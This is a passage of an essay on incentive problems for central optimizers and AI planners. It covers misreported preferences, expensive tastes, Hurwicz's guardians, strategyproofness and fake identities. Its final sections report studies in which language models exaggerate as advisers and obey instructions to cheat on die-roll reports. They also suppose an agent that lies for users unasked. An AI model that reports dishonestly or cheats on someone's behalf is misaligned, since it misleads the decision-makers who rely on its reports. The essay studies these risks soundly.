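Carla would do better to keep her ideal of 25 and become more sensitive to the cold, for example by giving away her warm clothes. The table shows what happens if each unit of her discomfort becomes 2, 5 or 10 times as intense and the optimizer minimizes the true total.

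| Carla's sensitivity | Temperature | Ann's discomfort | Ben's discomfort | Carla's discomfort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.0 | 9 | 1 | 16 | 26 |
| 2 | 22.0 | 16 | 4 | 18 | 38 |
| 5 | 23.3 | 28 | 11 | 15 | 53 |
| 10 | 24.0 | 36 | 16 | 10 | 62 |

A small change makes Carla worse off, but a large one benefits her even by her new standard. Total discomfort more than doubles even though the optimizer makes no mistake about anyone's preferences.

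Philosophers call a related problem "expensive tastes". In 1981, Ronald Dworkin imagined a man called Louis who deliberately cultivates a taste for things like plovers' eggs and old claret. If society aims to make everyone equally well off, it must now give Louis more money, at other people's expense. Dworkin thought this unfair and used it as an argument against equality of welfare.

An optimizer that maximizes total welfare would treat Louis differently. Suppose it divides $100 between him and a neighbour, and each person's welfare is the square root of the money they receive. Louis then changes his tastes so that he needs either twice or half as much money for the same welfare.

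| Louis's tastes | Louis's money if the optimizer maximizes the total | Louis's welfare | Louis's money if it equalizes welfare | Louis's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | $50 | 7.1 | $50 | 7.1 |
| Twice as expensive | $33 | 4.1 | $67 | 5.8 |
| Half as expensive | $67 | 11.5 | $33 | 8.2 |

Expensive tastes bring Louis more money only from the optimizer that equalizes welfare. Even then he ends up less well off than before, so he would have a reason to develop them only if he wanted something besides welfare, such as a more refined life. Under the optimizer that maximizes the total, he gains by learning to enjoy each dollar more. His neighbour's welfare falls from 7.1 to 5.8, but the total rises, so the change is an improvement by the optimizer's own standard, whereas Carla's change lowered the total. Robert Nozick described the extreme case in 1974, a "utility monster" that gets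 so much from every resource that maximizing the total means giving it everything.

Dworkin proposed giving people equal resources instead of equal welfare and letting them bear the cost of their own tastes. Feeding America's shares work similarly. But an optimizer that divided resources this way would no longer be maximizing welfare. G. A. Cohen objected in 1989 that some people cannot help having expensive tastes, and that society should compensate them but not people like Louis. An optimizer that followed his advice would have to know how people came to want things as well as what they want.

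People have only limited control over their preferences. Louis may need years to learn to enjoy claret, and he may never succeed. Changing one's circumstances is often easier, as when Carla gives away her warm clothes. An optimizer will find this hard to prevent even if it knows exactly why she did it. Suppose she is now five times as sensitive to the cold. If the optimizer keeps the room at 21 degrees, her discomfort is 80 and the total is 90. If it raises the temperature to 23.3, the total is 53. Once the clothes are gone, raising the temperature is the better choice by the optimizer's own measure, and Carla can count on that when she decides whether to give them away.

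## What computing power, binding promises and large numbers would change

The impossibility theorems hold however fast a planner can calculate. Gibbard and Satterthwaite treated a voting rule as a list that gives the outcome for each combination of ballots, so their proofs don't depend on how long it takes to find the winner. Hurwicz's theorem likewise covers every mechanism, however much calculation it needs. A faster computer can still help a planner use rules that were too slow before, or learn things without asking people to report them.

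With Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments, no one can gain by lying if the optimizer finds the outcome with the highest total value. But a city that can build any combination of 50 projects that affect one another has about a million billion combinations to compare, so it may have to settle for a good combination instead of the best one. Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen showed that people may then gain by lying. More computing power would help the city find the best combination, but it would not prevent collusion or stop rich and poor people from valuing money differently.

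### The dispute over AI planning

AI has revived the argument about central planning, much of which concerns whether a machine could gather and process enough information. In *Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence*, Fernández-Villaverde (2020) thinks people's incentives are the harder problem. His example is his own department at the University of Pennsylvania, where a planner assigns about 32 economists to courses. Finding the best assignment from their stated preferences takes a couple of hours with a spreadsheet. But a professor who wouldn't much mind teaching a large class on a new topic asks for a small class on an old one, because saying so would get him more work for the same pay.

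The department could ask each professor what pay he would want for each course, then set pay so that every course had a teacher. A professor who believed his colleagues disliked large classes would then ask for more than he needed to teach one. From the day he was hired, he could also behave in ways that misled them about his own tastes.

Fernández-Villaverde concludes that markets are the only reliable way to get people to reveal such information. His example doesn't establish this, because a seller with few competitors can hold out for a higher price in a market too. He concedes in a footnote that an incentive-compatible way of assigning the courses may exist, but expects it to be too complicated to extend to larger problems.

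Gmeiner and Harper, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation*, accept that AI weakens the older arguments of Mises and Hayek, but they expect false information to be a serious problem. Managers might distort data to earn bonuses, or to stay popular locally by keeping more workers than they need. Gmeiner and Harper compare them to drivers who put mannequins in the passenger seat to use carpool lanes. They also argue that as a plan covers more of the economy, misleading the planner becomes the only way to get ahead.

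They add that such abuses would be hard to detect because an AI planner must take the information it receives as given. This is overstated, because Gosplan already compared requests for electricity with average use, and an AI system could make far more such comparisons, for example between a factory's reports and its customers' receipts.

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI favours central control. Local managers have kept control partly because nobody else knew what they knew, and AI can turn more of that knowledge into data that headquarters can copy. For example, Walmart's head office can use sales records to learn what customers want without asking the shop manager.

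Their model covers managers' effort but not whether they report honestly. A manager who owns her café has a reason to learn the neighbourhood's tastes, because she can keep some of the benefit even if she falls out with headquarters. If headquarters owns both the café and the knowledge, she has less reason to make the effort. The model assumes that AI makes her knowledge transferable. But if she has to supply some of it herself, she may withhold it, as Soviet directors hid their spare capacity.

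Sales records are informative partly because customers had to pay. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) argues that people do not know some of what they want until they have to choose under a binding constraint, such as a limited budget. The paper accepts that its argument would fail if someone showed how to reveal preferences without such constraints. But a central optimizer can impose constraints itself, as Feeding America does by giving food banks limited budgets of invented money. The argument is therefore stronger against planners who abolish budgets than against central optimizers in general.

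Much like Kirzner, Boettke and Candela argue in *On the feasibility of technosocialism* (2023) that computation cannot replace the process by which competitors discover what goods are worth. If they are right, a planner would lack some knowledge even if everyone reported honestly.

Some defenders of planning take the reporting problem seriously. In a passage quoted by P2P Foundation's *Problem with Technosocialism*, Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell wrote in 1993 that planners need "the right measures and incentives" for people to supply accurate information. They would have engineers register production methods with the planners, who might later ask them to put those methods into practice. Planners would also send more resources to enterprises whose products sold for a high price relative to the labour needed to make them, so an enterprise that overstated the labour it needed would lose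 a chance to grow. This gives managers who want to expand a reason to be honest, but managers who want an easy life could still gain by exaggerating their needs.

*Max*, a thought experiment about an AI with unlimited computing power, concludes that such incentive problems would persist if the AI set quantities. It recommends instead keeping markets and having the AI adjust prices through taxes and subsidies, such as a tax that makes polluters pay for the harm they cause. But to set that tax, the AI would have to know how much people value clean air, which they may have reason to misstate.

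Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, analyses a simulation in which a computer planner did much better than two kinds of market, and warns that several design choices favoured the planner. One part of the simulation tested whether people could gain by exaggerating their needs. The planner divided a good in proportion to reported needs and compared each report with an imperfect audit. It penalized any difference, and did so much more heavily if the difference was over 24%. The 1,500 simulated people multiplied their true needs by random factors between 1.15 and 2.4, and on average they lost by doing so.

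Fernández Salguero acknowledges that this does not prove that honesty is safe. Everyone exaggerated at once, so much of the effect cancelled out, and most of the lies were large enough to trigger the heavy penalty. One person telling a smaller lie could have gained. Under the simulation's formula, someone with an average need that the audit measures exactly would raise her payoff from 1 to about 1.18 if she alone exaggerated by 20%. The audit protects the planner against larger lies, and computing power would help only if it made the audit more accurate.

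### Who could rewrite the program?

A computer planner might be easier to bind to a promise than a human one. Its owner could publish a program that uses each report once and then deletes it, so that nobody could use an honest report to set a harder target later.

Even an imperfect promise could work. In the two-year example from Freixas and colleagues, an efficient firm gains 75 by hiding its efficiency. By revealing it, the firm gains 100 if the planner keeps the same terms in the second year, but only 50 if he raises the charge. If the firm thinks he will raise the charge with probability q, it expects to gain 100 − 50q by being honest, so it will reveal its efficiency if q is below one half.

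But someone has to keep the program fixed. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) asked who makes the enforcers of a rule obey it. Economists often call a Nash equilibrium self-enforcing because nobody gains by changing only their own action. Hurwicz objected that they usually consider only the actions the rules allow. Someone might still gain by breaking the rules, and officials might not deliver the outcome the rules require. For a computer planner, the forbidden actions include secretly changing the program and keeping reports the owner had promised to delete.

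If every guard needs another guard, the chain never ends. Hurwicz suggested several ways out:

- A physical device can enforce a rule, such as one that slashes the tyres of cars leaving a car park by the wrong exit.
- Some people obey the rules on principle and have enough power or standing to make others obey them. Hurwicz called them "intervenors".
- Voters can remove officials who tolerate corruption.
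- Guards can watch one another in a circle, so that the first guard watches the last.

He also described senior judicial officials who set up a sting operation against bribery in an agency, probably because it helped their careers.

Like the tyre-slashing device, a fixed program applies its rule without anyone having to decide to. But its owner can change it, just as the owner of the car park can remove the device. Elected officials may not be able to prevent such changes. Gmeiner and Harper expect AI planning to shift power from officials to programmers, because officials would be accountable for decisions that only the programmers could explain. Outside auditors could make secret changes harder by checking that the program in use matched the published one, but the owner could still change the program openly after people had submitted their reports.

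A program that nobody could change would also keep applying a bad rule after everyone noticed the fault. The owner could instead make a narrower promise to improve the rule when necessary but never use old reports against the people who gave them. Even this promise may be hard to keep if the owner trains an AI model on the reports, because deleting them afterwards does not remove what the model has learned.

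### When one report hardly matters

Hammond's theorem about markets assumed that each person was a negligible part of the economy. John Roberts and Andrew Postlewaite had already studied large but finite economies in 1976. They showed that under certain conditions, the most a trader can gain by misreporting to a market-clearing mechanism falls towards zero as the number of traders grows.

In the two-trader example from the discussion of Hurwicz's theorem, the gain from lying shrinks quickly as more people join. Person 1 has a utility of 0.5 if both traders are honest, and she can raise it to almost 0.71 by exaggerating how much she cares about good X. If there are two people of each kind and the other three are honest, her best lie gains her only 0.018. With ten people of each kind, it gains her 0.0006.

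The main condition is that a small change in demand causes only a small change in price. In some economies, a slight change in one person's report can make the market-clearing price jump, so the gain from lying may remain large.

Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish extended the idea to other mechanisms in 2019. They call a mechanism "strategyproof in the large" if, for any small amount ε, no false report gains a person more than ε on average once the population is large enough. This must hold for every probability distribution of the others' reports, as long as those reports are independent and every possible report has some chance of occurring.

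Many familiar rules fail this test. In a large city that uses the Boston school mechanism, one family has almost no effect on which schools fill up, but it can still gain a lot by not wasting its first choice on a school it has little chance of getting. The Harvard course draft has the same weakness. An auction of many identical items fails if winners pay what they bid, because a bidder can save money by bidding just above the lowest winning bid, but it passes if all winners pay the same market-clearing price.

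In a large population, an optimizer may lose little by adopting this weaker standard. Azevedo and Budish showed that if a mechanism has an equilibrium that meets certain continuity conditions, another mechanism that is strategyproof in the large can produce nearly the same outcomes. As in the revelation principle, people report truthfully to the new mechanism, which then chooses each person's best strategy for her. It uses the reports to estimate what the population is like, so the designer does not have to know this in advance.

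Lies can do substantial harm even when each person gains little by lying. Suppose 300 people share a building, and 100 want it at 18 degrees, like Ann, 100 at 20, like Ben, and 100 at 25, like Carla. The controller averages their reports, which must be between 15 and 40. If everyone is honest, it sets the temperature to 21, and total discomfort is 2,600. If everyone exaggerates as much as is useful to them, the temperature settles at 23.3, as it did with three people, and total discomfort is about 4,230.

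In a large population, each person's lie makes almost no difference. When someone who wants 18 degrees reports 15, she lowers the average by only a hundredth of a degree, so even a slight reluctance to lie might keep her honest. But if nothing discourages people from lying, a large population can suffer as much harm per person as a small one.

### Groups and invented people

The results about large populations also assume that people act separately. If 80 of the people in the building who want 25 degrees all report 40 while everyone else is honest, the temperature rises from 21 to 25.

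One person could get the same result by registering 80 people who do not exist and reporting 40 for each of them. A rule that withstands lies by groups of real people may fail against invented people. If the controller uses the middle report, the people who want 25 degrees cannot gain by exaggerating together. But adding 101 invented people who report 25 would raise the middle report from 20 to 25.

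Payments can fail in the same way. In the park example, A and B could collude to get an inefficient park built without paying anything. A could do this alone by registering under two names and reporting $100 under each.

Something similar happened in 2017, when the US Federal Communications Commission invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules. These rules stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. The New York Attorney General's office reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. A campaign for repeal, funded by broadband companies, was responsible for about 8.5 million of the fake comments, many of which used real people's names without their consent. A 19-year-old college student who opposed repeal used software to submit more than 7.7 million under invented names.

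The commission repealed the rules in December 2017. It did not have to treat the comments as votes, so the fake ones may not have affected its decision. But if an optimizer had calculated the outcome directly from the comments, the fake ones would have had most of the influence.

Better language models make invented people harder to detect because the models can write a different comment for each one. In 2019, Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used a language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's health programme for people with low incomes. These were more than half of the comments the federal government received on the proposal, and people could not reliably tell them from comments written by humans. Weiss then told the government about them so it could remove them.

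An optimizer can limit false identities by verifying who people are and accepting one report from each. But verification may exclude people without the right documents, and it cannot stop real people from coordinating their reports. It also links each report to a name, which makes it more important that the optimizer's owner keep any promise about how it will use the report.

### Lies that are hard to find

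In 1989, John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick suggested that a voting rule might be safe in practice if profitable lies were too hard to compute. They found such a rule, a version of Copeland's. A computer can find the winner quickly, but no known method can quickly find a profitable false ballot in every large election where one exists, even if the voter knows everyone else's ballot.

The ordinary Borda count lacks this protection. A voter who knows the other ballots and wants a particular option to win can put it first, then fill the remaining places one at a time, each with an option that will not overtake it. If this method fails, no other ballot would work.

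Even for difficult rules, the protection applies only to the hardest cases, and most elections may be much easier to manipulate. Bartholdi and James Orlin proved in 1991 that finding a profitable lie can be computationally hard under the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the weakest option and transfers its votes. In 2010, Toby Walsh tested how hard it was in simulated and real elections. In almost all of them, a computer easily found a profitable lie for one voter or proved that none existed.

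Until recently, an ordinary voter would have needed special software to calculate her best misreport. An AI agent that reports on her behalf could do this without being asked. It would still need to estimate what other people will report, but it could often do so from past results. Fickinger and colleagues have shown that a computer can also quickly calculate the best false demonstration to give a system that learns from behaviour.

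### AI agents that report for people

Experiments have tested whether AI agents would tell such lies, using a 1982 economic model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. An adviser knows a number between 0 and 1 and sends a message to a decision-maker, who then chooses an action. The decision-maker wants the action to equal the number, while the adviser wants it to be higher by an amount b. The adviser can say anything without penalty.

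If the decision-maker believed exact numbers, the adviser would add b to the truth. A decision-maker who expected this would subtract b, and the adviser would then have a reason to add more. In equilibrium, the adviser can therefore be believed only if she is vague. When b is 0.12, the most informative equilibrium has only two messages, "below 0.26" and "above 0.26". The decision-maker responds with the midpoint of the range, 0.13 or 0.63. If the number is exactly 0.26, the adviser wants an action of 0.38, which is halfway between those two responses, so she is indifferent between the messages. She prefers the first message if the number is lower and the second if it is higher.

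In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models the adviser's role and collected almost 40,000 messages. Without hints about the equilibrium, the models usually stated the true number plus b. When b was 0.01, for example, 99.5% of their reports were within 0.002 of that sum. It made little difference whether the instructions emphasized honesty or told the models to maximize their own payoff.

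This exaggeration gained the models nothing, because the simulated decision-maker had learned from their messages how to correct for it. A planner who took the same reports at face value would have chosen exactly the action the adviser wanted. A planner who received reports from many agents would have to work out how much each one was exaggerating.

The researchers then told the models how many ranges the equilibrium had. The four models designed for step-by-step reasoning stated a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the size of b, while the other four almost never did. So some models could describe the strategic answer but did not use it without a hint. Using it would usually have made them worse off, because the decision-maker had already adjusted to their messages. Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore caution that the results do not show what these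 models would do if being vague benefited them. More capable models have since appeared.

The experiment gave each model a goal of its own, but in 2025 Nils Köbis and colleagues tested whether machines would cheat for someone else. Participants earned more money for reporting higher die rolls. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they could let a machine report for them, telling it only how far to favour profit over accuracy, fewer than 20% chose full honesty. In further tests, language models were much more likely than human assistants to obey an instruction to cheat as much as possible. Explicitly forbidding the models to cheat at the task reduced their cheating but usually did not eliminate it.

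These models did not have to find a profitable lie, because reporting a six was obviously best. The greater risk in this experiment came from people who found it easier to cheat through a machine. An agent that could find profitable lies on its own might cheat for someone who had only asked it for a good result.

AI agents could also make some reports more accurate. Under deferred acceptance, an agent that understood the rule would rank a program's funded place above its unfunded one, which many Israeli psychology applicants failed to do. Under the Boston mechanism, agents could give families who don't understand the rule the same strategic advice as everyone else. This would remove one source of unfairness but leave the school district with fewer honest rankings to learn from.

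If many people use the same AI system, their reports may no longer be independent. Suppose 80 of the people in the building who want 25 degrees ask the same assistant to make them comfortable, and it reports 40 degrees for each. The temperature then rises as it would if they had formed a group, even though they have never spoken to each other.
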